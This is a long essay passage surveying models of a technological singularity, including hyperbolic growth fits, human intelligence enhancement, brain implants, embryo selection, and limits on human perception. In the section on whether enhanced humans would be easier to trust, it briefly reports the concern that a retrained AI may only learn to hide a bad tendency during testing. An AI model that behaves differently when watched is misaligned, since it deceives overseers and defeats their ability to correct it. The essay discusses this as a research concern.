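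Scott Alexander's essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019) argues that population and technology drove each other upward until population growth slowed in the 1960s. In his account, industrial machinery made up for some of the missing people by doing physical work, but it didn't produce researchers, so the growth curve lost the input that had been making it steeper.

### Hanson's growth modes

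Robin Hanson modeled a similar historical record without output ever becoming infinite. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes. The economy's doubling time is fixed within each mode, and the great changes happen when one mode replaces another.

| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
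|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

World output grew a few hundredfold during each growth mode before the next took over. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another mode could begin within the next century. If growth sped up as much as it did in the previous two transitions, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days.

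Hanson's figure for industry is the pace toward which his fitted curve was heading, and the world economy has never sustained it. An economy growing at 3% a year, roughly the present rate, doubles in about 23 years, and the same speed-ups would shorten that to one to two months. That would still be an extraordinary change, but the economy would remain finite on every date.

Hanson's modes and von Foerster's hyperbola imply different patterns of growth during the farming era. The hyperbola requires growth to have sped up throughout those ten thousand years, whereas Hanson's model requires a steady rate except near the beginning and end. Good data could decide between them, but nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and the figures researchers use for such dates are largely guesses. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*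 (2020) that the evidence is too weak to show a smooth acceleration, and that a few separate revolutions could also explain the record.

His argument matters for forecasting. If growth follows a hyperbola, the acceleration is one continuous process, and its past gives some guidance about the date of the singularity. If growth instead jumped twice for separate reasons, those jumps give very little evidence of when a third will come, or whether there will be one.

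### Roodman's model of world output

The most careful modern version of the hyperbola is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Roodman fitted a curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. He used output because it still reflects technological progress when extra wealth no longer increases the population.

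Von Foerster's equation gives one exact curve, and any departure from it counts as an error. Roodman added random shocks to the equation itself, so that a plague or a lucky series of inventions changes all later growth. Running such a model many times produces a range of dates instead of a single one, and in half of Roodman's runs output became infinite by 2047.

Roodman didn't present 2047 as a forecast. He regarded infinite output as impossible and as a sign that the equation leaves something out. One omission is natural resources. When he extended the model so that production could use them up, the economy could collapse as well as explode. He also found that the model fits the past imperfectly, with growth surprisingly fast around the industrial revolution and surprisingly slow since about 1970. The model's shocks are independent of one another, so it can't represent a half-century slowdown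 well.

Under the simple squared equation, the time left until output becomes infinite is one divided by the growth rate. World output grew by roughly 5% a year in the 1960s, which put infinity 20 years away, in the 1980s. Growth has since slowed to 3%, which puts infinity 33 years away, around 2059. The predicted date is therefore further off now than it was sixty years ago. Roodman's equation uses a different power, so his dates differ, but slower growth delays them too.

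He still thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result, because economists normally assume that future growth will be steady, although it has not been steady over the long run. A model that fits only the past century will miss any change as large as the industrial revolution, because its data include no such change.

### Cities that need ever faster innovation

The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, with three colleagues, found a finite-time singularity in data on cities. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), they compared cities of different sizes in the United States, Europe and China. Large cities need less road and cable per person than small ones, but their wages, output and inventions rise roughly in proportion to population raised to the power 1.15. A city with twice the population produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11% more per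 resident.

Bettencourt and colleagues then asked what this would mean for growth if a city spends its output partly on maintaining itself and partly on growing. In simplified form:

dN/dt = pN^1.15 − qN

The first term is what the city produces, and the second is the upkeep of its existing population. Because the power, 1.15, is greater than one, production increasingly exceeds upkeep once the city is large enough, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. The city would grow exponentially if the power were one, and would settle at a stable size, as an animal does in adulthood, if it were below one.

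No city has infinite resources, so growth on this path must end in stagnation or collapse unless something changes the constants p and q. Bettencourt and colleagues thought that major innovations, on the scale of the steam engine or the computer, change these constants and in effect restart the equation with a later date for infinity. But the city is bigger at each restart, so the time to infinity is shorter than before.

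The time a large city has before it needs the next major innovation is roughly proportional to 1 divided by N^0.15, where N is its population, so each tenfold increase in population shortens that time by about 30%. If a city of one million people had 50 years, a city of ten million would have about 35, and one of a hundred million about 25. The intervals add up to a finite total, about 170 years in this example. Innovation therefore only postpones the infinity, because innovations would eventually have to arrive infinitely fast.

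This model comes closest to the idea that people can't keep up, since it requires the same population to absorb major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals. Its weakness is that it uses comparisons between cities to predict growth. Larger cities may be more productive because productive places attract people, in which case making a city bigger would not raise its productivity as much as the comparisons suggest. The measured power also depends on where researchers draw a city's boundaries. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tried many boundaries for cities in England and Wales and found that most quantities rose roughly in proportion to population, which means a power of about one. The model does not predict a singularity if the power is exactly one.

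### What a fitted infinity means

A hyperbolic model has to fail before its predicted date, but the fit doesn't show which of its assumptions will fail or what will happen next. Population growth slowed because families had fewer children, but an invention might rescue a city, and an economy might collapse for lack of resources or settle into a faster steady growth rate, like one of Hanson's modes.

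The date is therefore the latest point by which the model must fail, and it can fail long before then. Population growth dropped below von Foerster's curve about fifty years before the supposed doomsday of November 2026, so nothing special had to happen on that date. If world output stopped following a hyperbola in the 1970s, Roodman's 2047 and the 2029 that Korotayev obtained from Kurzweil's chart no longer have any special significance either.

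None of these models depends on AI. Von Foerster's equation describes only population, and Kremer's mechanism adds ideas that people have and copy. The model by Bettencourt and colleagues requires major innovations, but they can be of any kind. Roodman's equation has no separate term for machines. Hanson's fit doesn't specify what would cause a fourth mode, although he has argued elsewhere that the most likely cause is machines able to replace human workers.

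On this view, AI would matter because it could replace the part of Kremer's loop that broke. A richer society no longer produces more children, but it could buy more computers, and if these can do research, more wealth would again mean more researchers. Alexander suggests that this could revive the cancelled singularity. Showing that the loop had restarted would require the growth rate of the world economy to keep rising over several decades. Faster research at a few AI companies would not be enough. The growth rate is still well below the roughly 5% a year of the 1960s.

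## The view that enhanced humans will bring the singularity

In Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas, invention speeds up only as the population grows, but it would also speed up if people became more intelligent. Some futurists expect the first superhuman minds to be enhanced humans, who would then use their greater intelligence to improve themselves further. In this view, the singularity is a change in people, and computers matter mainly as tools for thinking.

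### Vinge on intelligence amplification

In his 1993 paper, Vinge called the routes to the singularity through computer networks and closer links between people and computers "intelligence amplification", or IA. He thought IA was already happening, mostly unnoticed by the engineers responsible, because every improvement in people's access to information adds to their natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

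Vinge considered intelligence amplification (IA) very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. The argument is that someone building an AI has to work out what a mind is and then construct all of it, while someone amplifying a human mind starts with one that works, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. This was reasonable in 1993, but the developers of language models later trained their systems on enormous amounts of text without first working out how a human mind operates.

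He suggested a range of projects, most of which an ordinary computer science department could have started at once:

- teams in which a person's intuition guides a computer's search for the best solution to a problem;
- closer partnership between artists and graphics programs;
- chess tournaments open to teams of one human and one computer;
- computer access for people who are away from a desk;
- decision-support programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving it;
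- software that lets a group work as a single "combination organism";
- the internet as a joint tool of people and machines, which he thought was advancing fastest.

Smartphones, image generators and chatbots have since delivered much of this list. Vinge also wanted research on direct links to the brain. He thought even a link carrying 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new high-speed pathway to an adult brain would be much harder, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes.

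Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would prove clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change, but he couldn't convince himself that it was. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that evolution has taught human beings to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind designed from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human mind based on "fang and talon".

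Vinge repeated the warning in notes for a talk to AI researchers. He observed in *The Technological Singularity* (2010) that many enthusiasts find IA comforting because a person who kept getting smarter might find the singularity as easy to follow as earlier technological revolutions. He didn't think extreme amplification would be especially safe if it came abruptly, since "we humans are naturally bloody-minded", but he allowed that it could come gradually.

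The speed of enhancement determines how far the first users get ahead. Suppose each new enhancement reaches the general public five years after its first users. If enhancements double people's ability every ten years, the first users are about 1.4 times as able as everyone else. If they double it every year, the first users are 32 times as able.

In Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", scientists connect the brain of a chimpanzee named Norman to a computer, and the knowledge it gives him makes him clever enough to escape and hard to catch. Readers can follow Norman because the link raises him to roughly their own level. Vinge later recalled trying to write about the first human to receive such a link. The magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected the attempt, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

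### Kurzweil's merger and the "cybernetic singularity"

In Kurzweil's current account, the singularity comes largely from people becoming far more intelligent by connecting their brains to AI. At an event in California in September 2026, he said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Phones already give people access to AI, but Kurzweil thinks they slow communication between people and AI. He doesn't expect people to be able to opt out for long, and has said that anyone who decides not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate" (quoted in The Nation, 2026).

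If the merger brought the millionfold gain that Kurzweil predicts, and the brain itself stayed the same, the machine part would do almost all of the thinking. A critic could fairly call the result an AI with a person attached. In his 2010 notes, Vinge gives a possible answer, which he paraphrased from the novelist David Brin. The computers would act as an extra layer of cortex, and the organic part would keep wanting things and setting goals, which it has always been good at. That answer works only while the person's goals direct the machine part. If the machine part also shaped what the person wanted, the human contribution would be hard to identify.

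Kyle Munkittrick, a blogger for *Discover* magazine, wanted the merger of humans and computers to replace the AI singularity. In *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity*, Munkittrick (2011) argued that people are better than computers at imagination and abstraction, while computers are better at calculation and retrieving data. He compared the two to the right and left halves of a brain. His "cybernetic singularity" would occur when the interface between them was so perfect that neither the person nor an outside observer could tell where the brain stopped and the computer began.

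He claimed several advantages for this version:

- A person can consent to an implant, whereas nobody can ask a new artificial mind whether it wants to exist.
- Engineers would not have to reproduce imagination, which they didn't understand.
- The technology already existed in a crude form, such as cochlear implants for deaf people.
- Nobody would suddenly get far ahead of other augmented people, because interfaces would improve gradually, so there would be no hard takeoff.

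The last of these assumes the gradual pace that Vinge hoped for and gives little reason to expect it.

Munkittrick's main evidence was "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer. Garry Kasparov, the champion who had lost to Deep Blue, played the first such match in 1998, five years after Vinge suggested the idea. At the time, a person with a computer could beat either one alone. Engines have since become much stronger. In top correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, almost every game now ends in a draw, which suggests that the human partner no longer adds much. Chess may therefore show a temporary stage in partnerships between people and machines rather than a permanent division of labour.

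His other premises have held up no better. He believed that computers could not do any "right-brain" thinking, and invited readers to correct him, but programs now write fiction and paint pictures. He also saw no economic point in machines that do what people naturally do well, but employers pay people to do those things, so they have an obvious reason to want such machines. The advantage of consent remains, because it doesn't depend on what computers can't do.

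### Brain–computer interfaces in 2026

*The Merge*, Vance's cover story for *LIFE*, explains that Silicon Valley calls the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one "the Merge". The best-known pioneer of the Merge is Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-interface company. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by intending to, and he uses it to browse the web and play chess.

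More than thirty people have taken part in Neuralink's work. In November 2026 the company announced that American regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the stage meant to produce the evidence for approval. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the device remains experimental and that a successful trial would not automatically bring it to market.

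China has gone further with a less ambitious device. In March 2026 its regulator approved NEO, an implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, after hospitals had tested it in 32 cases, according to Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). BrainFacts' *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use* (2026) reports that no country had previously approved a brain–computer interface for commercial use. The first commercial patient, a man who had lost much of the use of his hand in a car accident ten years earlier, received the implant on 13 July. Liu (2026) writes in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that the system picks up signals from outside the membrane that covers the brain and uses them to drive an assistive device that moves the hand.

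Both implants restore something that illness or injury has taken away. They carry commands out of the brain, whereas Kurzweil's merger also needs a fast channel into the parts of the brain that reason, not just those that hear or see. A healthy person with a mouse can already do most of what Arbaugh's implant lets him do. These devices are good evidence that electronics can work with a living brain for years, but nobody has yet used one to make a person more intelligent.

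Two start-ups want to avoid surgery. Subsense, which Kurzweil advises, plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap, so that they can read and stimulate neurons. Oreskovic reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and that the cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up. The other start-up, Conduit, trains AI models to turn brain signals recorded from outside the head into text. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026), a researcher who joined Conduit in July imagines a morning in 2027. She looks at a badly labelled graph while wearing a headband, the software works out what is bothering her, and an AI agent corrects the labels. She calls the scene optimistic but highly plausible. Even if it comes true, she would have a faster way to give instructions, but most of the added intelligence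 would be in the agent.

### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

Other writers expect the improvement to come from biology. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce applies Good's argument to human beings, or "organic robots" as he calls them, who would rewrite their own genes as a programmer rewrites code. He describes two versions of the process, one much faster than the other.

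In the slower version, parents choose or edit their children's genes. Those children grow up more intelligent and design even more intelligent children. Pearce expects the gains to accumulate over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He calls this a momentous discontinuity but "not a BioSingularity", because it would be too slow.

In the faster version, which Pearce expects later this century, adults edit the genes in their own bodies, starting with single genes and working up to hundreds. Each edit that improves their thinking helps them plan the next, and nobody has to wait for a child to grow up. They might also grow new neurons and enlarge their skulls to make room for them. Computers would simulate each edit before anyone tried it, so advances in AI would speed up biological self-improvement instead of making it obsolete. Pearce expects this growth to be hardly noticeable at first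 and then explosive.

His own example shows how difficult the editing could be. In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice learned better but also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the experiment might add a second edit to dull pain, but that edit would need monitoring too, because failure of the gene involved can abolish the feeling of pain entirely. Ten edits form 45 pairs in which one edit might interfere with the other, and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger combinations.

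Proper trials would take decades, and Pearce doubts that ethics committees would approve them. He therefore expects "biohackers" to experiment on themselves. Skipping the trials would save time but weaken the feedback loop. People differ in their genes, upbringing and luck, so a biohacker who felt smarter after an edit could hardly tell whether the edit was the cause, or whether to build on it.

Pearce is also unsure whether even the faster process is a "singularity" in more than a metaphorical sense. He suggests that it might create an event horizon for unenhanced people, who could not predict or understand what lay beyond it. But he warns that the image can mislead, because a traveller could cross the horizon of a very large black hole without noticing anything, whereas he expects the change in human consciousness to feel unlike anything people can now describe. He asks what the empirical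 content of that claim is but leaves the question open.

In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, published as a story in 1983 and as a novel in 1985, a biotechnologist named Vergil Ulam turns some of his own white blood cells into tiny thinking machines. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into his body. At first they improve his eyesight and health. Then the cells become collectively intelligent, rebuild him to suit themselves and spread to other people, until they have absorbed most of the population of North America. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* groups the novel with other fiction in which technology joins separate people into one. The novel's superior minds grow out of human biology, but Ulam doesn't become one of them in the way he intended and is closer to being their habitat.

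### Millidge's biosingularity

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, worked out what a biosingularity would require in an essay on his blog in November 2025. He had in mind a large population of people with genes selected for very high intelligence, whom some writers hope to see before anyone builds a superhuman AI. He listed five technologies:

| Technology | Purpose | State in 2025, by Millidge's account |
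|---|---|---|
| Eggs and sperm grown from other cells | An almost unlimited supply of embryos | Achieved in mice but not in humans |
| Artificial wombs | Births on a scale that surrogate mothers could not provide | No animal known to have developed in one from fertilisation to birth |
| Cheap, reliable sequencing of embryos | Reading each embryo's genes | Closest to ready |
| Very large genetic studies | Finding which genes affect which traits | Too few people, and poor measurements of the traits |
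| Reliable editing of many genes at once | Adding wanted genes directly | Still a major challenge |

Laboratories would create millions of embryos, read their genes, keep the best, and grow new eggs and sperm from those to begin another round. Several rounds are necessary because adding more embryos to a single round brings diminishing gains. The best of 10 random embryos scores about 1.5 standard deviations above their average on the measured trait, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million only about 4.9.

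Millidge mentions IQs in the 300s or higher, but warns that such figures assume the effects of many genes simply add up. They are also hard to interpret, because IQ ranks people against one another, and on the usual scale the highest-ranked of eight billion people would score about 195. He claims more cautiously that millions of people as intelligent as the greatest geniuses in history would transform technology almost as much as an AI singularity. Companies spend about $1 trillion a year on AI data centres. At a very rough $100,000 per child, the same amount would pay for ten million births a year.

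#### Twenty years against six months

The children would then have to grow up. Millidge allows 15 to 30 years to develop the technology and at least 20 more before the first enhanced people contribute to science, and he puts the biosingularity at least 40 to 50 years away. For comparison, suppose an AI developer releases a better model every six months:

| Event | Date | AI releases since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
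| The first large group of enhanced children is born | 2040–2055 | 30–60 |
| They reach the age of 20 | 2060–2075 | 70–100 |
| The children they design reach the age of 20 | 2080–2095 | 110–140 |

By the end of the century, people enhanced in this way could have completed one cycle of Good's loop, in which a better designer produces a still better one. In the twenty years each cycle takes, an AI developer with a release every six months would make 40 releases. If each human generation were twice as able as the last, which would be an extraordinary rate, AI would match it by improving 1.75% per release. If AI improved 10% per release, its ability would multiply by 45 in the same time.

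Laboratories could run many rounds of embryo selection in those twenty years, so the genes could improve faster than the table suggests. But the rounds wouldn't make the scientists running them more intelligent, which the explosion requires. A new AI release isn't always better at designing AI, either. The comparison also fails if progress in AI stalls or governments stop it, and Millidge thinks that is the main case in which biology would produce the explosion first.

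*The biological intelligence explosion*, a forum post, makes a similar case for editing adults. Its author thought modern food supplies could support a brain that used ten times as much energy. A commenter replied that such a brain would need about twice as much blood as the heart normally pumps to the whole body, and the author conceded that this might be a problem. Another commenter expected some moderately enhanced scientist to find it easier to build an AI than to push biology any further, which would end the biological explosion and start an AI intelligence explosion.

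#### Whether enhanced people would be easier to trust

People who favour the biological route often hope that enhanced humans would share human values, or would be clever enough to work out how to give machines those values. The forum post takes a mild version of this view, arguing that AI could be thoroughly alien, whereas an enhanced person can at least understand what other people care about. It adds that elaborate political systems exist because people can understand their neighbours' values without sharing them.

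Millidge argues that the problem would be harder with enhanced humans than with AI. Clever people can lie, plot and be corrupted by power. Researchers can copy an AI, pause it, return it to an earlier state, control what it learns from and read some of its reasoning without its noticing. They can't do any of this with a person. They would also have to predict character from genes, and each experiment would take twenty years and raise ethical objections. Once developers get one AI right, they can copy it, but every enhanced child would turn out differently.

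This account is convincing about how much more access researchers have to AI, but access doesn't guarantee success. Millidge admits that when retraining seems to have removed a bad tendency, the AI may only have learned to hide it during testing. Differences between people also offer some protection, because a hidden flaw in one AI would be present in every copy, whereas a population of ten million enhanced people would probably contain many who opposed the rest. His argument against the supposed advantage of shared biology is stronger. He thinks the values people most want to preserve come mainly from culture and language, which an AI can learn, and that inborn drives often conflict with those values.

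He doesn't think waiting would make the plan work either. Decades of neuroscience might let researchers inspect and correct a human brain as they now inspect AI. But scientists who understood the brain that well could probably copy it into a computer or write its methods into software, and they would then have AI without the enhanced children.

### Prescott's argument that it has already happened

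In *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence*, Tony Prescott (2013), a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, rejects the assumption that human intelligence stays the same until someone engineers an improvement. He accepts that the raw power of a single brain has changed little in about 100,000 years, but argues that people have never relied on single brains alone. They have stored knowledge and extended their reasoning with pigments, papyrus, the abacus, the telephone and the computer. Better tools produced more knowledge, which supported a larger, longer-lived and better-educated population, which in turn produced better tools. He considers this a runaway intelligence that is already well under way.

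He concludes that forecasters should compare AI with the collective intelligence of humanity and its tools, not with one person. Since AI is one of those tools, every advance in AI also raises this collective intelligence, so machines can't surpass it.

Part of this argument is persuasive. No single person could design a modern computer chip from nothing, so an AI that outperformed every individual might still be worse at designing chips than the industry. Good's fourth step is that a machine that surpasses every individual can design better machines than people can, but people working together can do more than any one of them. However, millions of copies of the machine working together could match them.

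The conclusion is weaker, because it is partly true by definition. If the collective includes the AI, it will always be at least as intelligent as the AI, even if the people in it contribute nothing. A more useful test would measure how much worse the collective performs without its human members. In chess, removing the humans once made such a team a good deal worse, but now it makes almost no difference. Prescott expects people to remain useful because brains and bodies do many things well that will be hard for machines, and because companies will have little reason to automate those things. Like Munkittrick's version of the claim, this argument underestimates how much companies would pay to automate them.

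### Whether the enhanced person survives

This kind of singularity appeals to people because they would live through it and benefit from it. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that they would. In an article quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), she grants for the sake of argument that microchips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness without extinguishing it. The resulting being would be conscious but might be a different person: "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you." Someone who enhanced their mind might unknowingly end their own life, and the new being would have all their memories and report that the enhancement had succeeded.

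In the same article, Kurzweil says that people have always expanded the way they think and that this is what makes them human. That may show that an enhanced being would still be human, but it doesn't answer Schneider's objection, which is about whether a particular patient would still exist.

Munkittrick replies that the change would be gradual, so the self would have time to absorb each addition. Gradualness does seem to matter, since few people think they died at some point between the ages of five and fifty, although almost everything about their minds changed. But Schneider is concerned with the total amount of change, and small steps can add up to any total. A person might survive every upgrade and still have nothing important in common with the being that results from all of them.

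The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way to accept this without despair. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, intention and character, which comes in degrees. On his view, the question of whether the enhanced being is "really" the same person may have no deep answer, and a patient should instead ask how much of what they care about would carry over.

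Vinge had reached a similar problem in 1993 by considering immortality. He thought a mind that never grew could not live forever in any worthwhile sense, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating loop of tape. To avoid this, it would have to grow, and eventually it might feel little kinship with the person it had been, though it would still contain everything that person was. If he is right, refusing enhancement protects the self only for an ordinary lifespan, and anyone who hopes to live much longer has to accept some version of the risk that Schneider describes.

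## The view that human senses and biology set the limit

Anyone who refuses enhancement keeps ordinary human senses, an ordinary brain and an ordinary lifespan. Those limits can themselves define the singularity, as the point where change becomes too fast for people to follow. The claim has five steps:

1. To call change "too fast to follow" is to compare its pace with an observer's capacity to follow it.
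2. That capacity depends on how much the observer can perceive, how quickly the observer can think, and how long the observer lives.
3. Evolution alters these limits far more slowly than people alter technology.
4. Any source of change could therefore cross the threshold, including AI, genetic engineering or many ordinary inventions arriving together.
5. The questions worth asking are about people: how much change they can absorb, and what happens to them when they get more.

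A threshold of this kind doesn't require any curve to reach infinity. Suppose a person can follow 100 important developments a year, and 10 now occur each year. If the number rises by two every year, it reaches 100 after 45 years. If it doubles every ten years, it reaches 100 after 33 years. If it follows a hyperbola whose first doubling takes ten years, it reaches 100 after 18 years, two years before the finite-time singularity.

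### Who holds which part

Nobody seems to have set out the whole claim in one place. The American writer Alvin Toffler made the strongest assertion about the limits themselves, arguing in *Future Shock* (1970) that they exist, that science could discover them, and that millions of people were about to exceed them. He did not call this a singularity.

The online essay *Singularity*, subtitled "Accelerating Acceleration", comes closest to step 4. It ties the singularity to technological progress itself instead of any single invention, and claims that it began when people first learned to speak. It also claims that human biology is not ready to adapt at the speed now approaching. But the essay only partly separates the singularity from AI, because it ends with self-improving AI as the most complete result of the process.

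A milder version of this view appears in the newsletter essay *The Limits of Perception*, which quotes a saying attributed to Goethe that the eyes see only what they are prepared to see. Its author wants readers to prepare themselves for superhuman AI. This is a much weaker claim than saying that biology sets the limit, because people can become better prepared.

Other writers use the comparison in step 1 without the other steps. Stiegler's 1989 story describes people overwhelmed by the effort to keep up. Kahn's definition in *Fortune* makes AI the cause, which drops step 4. Kurzweil expects growth to look vertical to a purely biological mind, but he attributes this to accelerating technology and expects people to escape it by merging with machines.

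### Toffler's future shock

Toffler coined "future shock" in 1965 by analogy with culture shock, the disorientation of a traveller in a country where familiar cues no longer work. Unlike the traveller, someone whose own society has changed cannot go home. Toffler thought people had a limited capacity for change, so even welcome changes could do harm if they came too quickly.

Toffler measured change against the human lifespan. The last 50,000 years contain about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. People spent the first 650 in caves, and most of the goods in use in 1970 had been developed during the 800th. Lifespan matters because it determines who has to adapt. If the tools of a trade change every 200 years, most workers never have to learn new ones, but if they change every ten years, someone with a forty-year career has to do so about four times.

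Toffler distinguished three kinds of psychological overload. Sensory overload is an excess of sights, sounds and other signals. Cognitive overload is more information than a person can process. Decision stress comes from having to make too many unfamiliar choices too quickly. He thought each made the others worse, and people responded by denying that anything had changed, withdrawing into apathy or becoming violent.

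Toffler's physical explanation began with the orientation response, the body's reaction to anything new. The pupils widen, the muscles tense and the heart rate changes. If the demand continues, the glands release hormones that make more energy available. In one Swedish experiment, a bland travel film lowered the stress hormones of a group of office workers, but a comedy raised them, as did a war film and a thriller. He concluded that adapting wears the body down even when the experience is pleasant. However, the experiment showed only a temporary rise in hormone levels, which may do no lasting damage.

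He also described an "adaptive range" of stimulation, outside which people stop coping. They can get too little, as in isolated Antarctic stations, or too much. His examples of too much came from soldiers, tornado survivors and travellers. One British-led soldier in Burma fell asleep under machine-gun fire, apparently from apathy rather than tiredness. After a tornado in Texas, a girl climbed through the broken window of a wrecked music shop and calmly bought a record.

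Battles and tornadoes are poor evidence about the effects of novelty, because they also involve danger, exhaustion and grief. Culture shock is a better comparison, since the traveller may be safe. Another of Toffler's cases shows why pace might matter. Former nomads had settled in rings around Khartoum, with tents furthest from the city, mud walls and tent roofs closer in, and mud walls and tin roofs closest. The planner Constantinos Doxiadis saw the rings as a way for families to become city people one step at a time. If that is right, people can absorb a very large change provided it comes in stages.

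### The life-change studies

Toffler's most scientific evidence came from Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, psychiatrists who had devised a scale to measure how much a person's life had changed. They asked people to rate how much adjustment various life events required. The death of a spouse scored 100 points, marriage 50, moving house 20 and a holiday 13. Someone who married, moved and took a holiday in the same year would score 83. The scale did not distinguish between good and bad changes, which suited Toffler's argument that change itself was the problem.

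In 1967 Rahe and a Navy colleague, Ransom Arthur, gave a questionnaire of this kind to about 3,000 men on three American cruisers before a six-month voyage, and later compared the scores with the ships' medical records. Toffler reports that the 10 percent of men who had the most change in the previous year had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent who had the least.

The result was real, but it was much less useful for prediction than he suggested. In the paper that Rahe and his colleagues published on the sailors in 1970, the correlation between life change and illness was 0.118. Squaring this shows that the scores could account for about 1.4% of the variation in illness. The groups with the highest and lowest scores can differ clearly even when a score is almost useless for predicting a particular sailor's illness. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed the wider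 research in *Science* in 1976 and found that correlations were typically below 0.30, which corresponds to at most 9% of the variation.

Later critics also pointed out that some items could be early signs of illness rather than causes. For example, the Navy questionnaire included changes in eating and sleeping, which often occur when a person is becoming depressed or unwell.

The most damaging result for Toffler came in 1975, when Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer separated desirable events from undesirable ones and found that only the undesirable ones were associated with distress. If they were right, the harm comes mainly from loss and trouble. A widower's risk of illness, for example, may rise because he is grieving rather than because his life has become less familiar.

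Stress itself does seem to affect health. In a study published in 1991, Sheldon Cohen and his colleagues put cold viruses into the noses of 394 healthy volunteers. About 27% of the least stressed developed colds, against 47% of the most stressed. But the study's measure of stress covered negative feelings, a sense of being unable to cope, and events that people judged to have affected them badly, rather than change as such.

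Even if personal change did cause illness, separate evidence would be needed to show that technological change does too. The scale counts events such as divorces, debts and new jobs, so someone who kept the same home, job and spouse while the internet arrived might score close to zero. New technology can raise the score by destroying jobs or forcing people to move, but the damage then depends on how it affects their lives. Rapid improvements that left their lives unchanged might do no harm.

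Toffler expected millions of ordinary people to suffer from future shock before 2000, yet doctors have never adopted it as a diagnosis. A futurist looking back at the book in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) thought a compelling case could be made on either side, but judged people more adaptable and resilient than Toffler had forecast. That judgment seems fair. The life-change research supports a link between hardship and illness, but it hasn't found a maximum rate of change that people can bear.

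### Ten bits per second

Two biologists at the California Institute of Technology have tried to measure a human limit more directly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information gained from the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from about a million, as in the game Twenty Questions. The estimate comes from a review of earlier studies, not from new experiments, according to *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* in Caltech Magazine.

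To calculate a rate, the researchers need a task that determines which differences count. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count, since it makes no difference to the text.

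Movement doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. The same method gives these rates for other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
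|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lit lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These rates differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is only a rough figure. The rate for speech is also too high, because it counts much of the redundancy in language.

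The estimate for the senses starts with the cones, the cells in the eye that detect colour. One cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million of them, which gives 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounding this to a billion and dividing by 10 bits per second gives a ratio of about 100 million.

The comparison exaggerates how much more information the senses take in than the typist produces. The billion bits per second is a capacity, and neighbouring cones usually send nearly the same signal, while the typist's rate counts only the unpredictable part of the text. If the researchers had treated the 26 letters and the space as equally likely, the typist's rate would have been nearly 50 bits per second.

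Estimates of how much information leaves the eye after the retina has compressed the image also vary widely. Zheng and Meister allow up to 100 million bits per second, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report an estimate of about 10 million, and *The restless brain* gives one million. Even the lowest estimate is 100,000 times the rate of human behaviour, so there is a large gap whichever figure is right.

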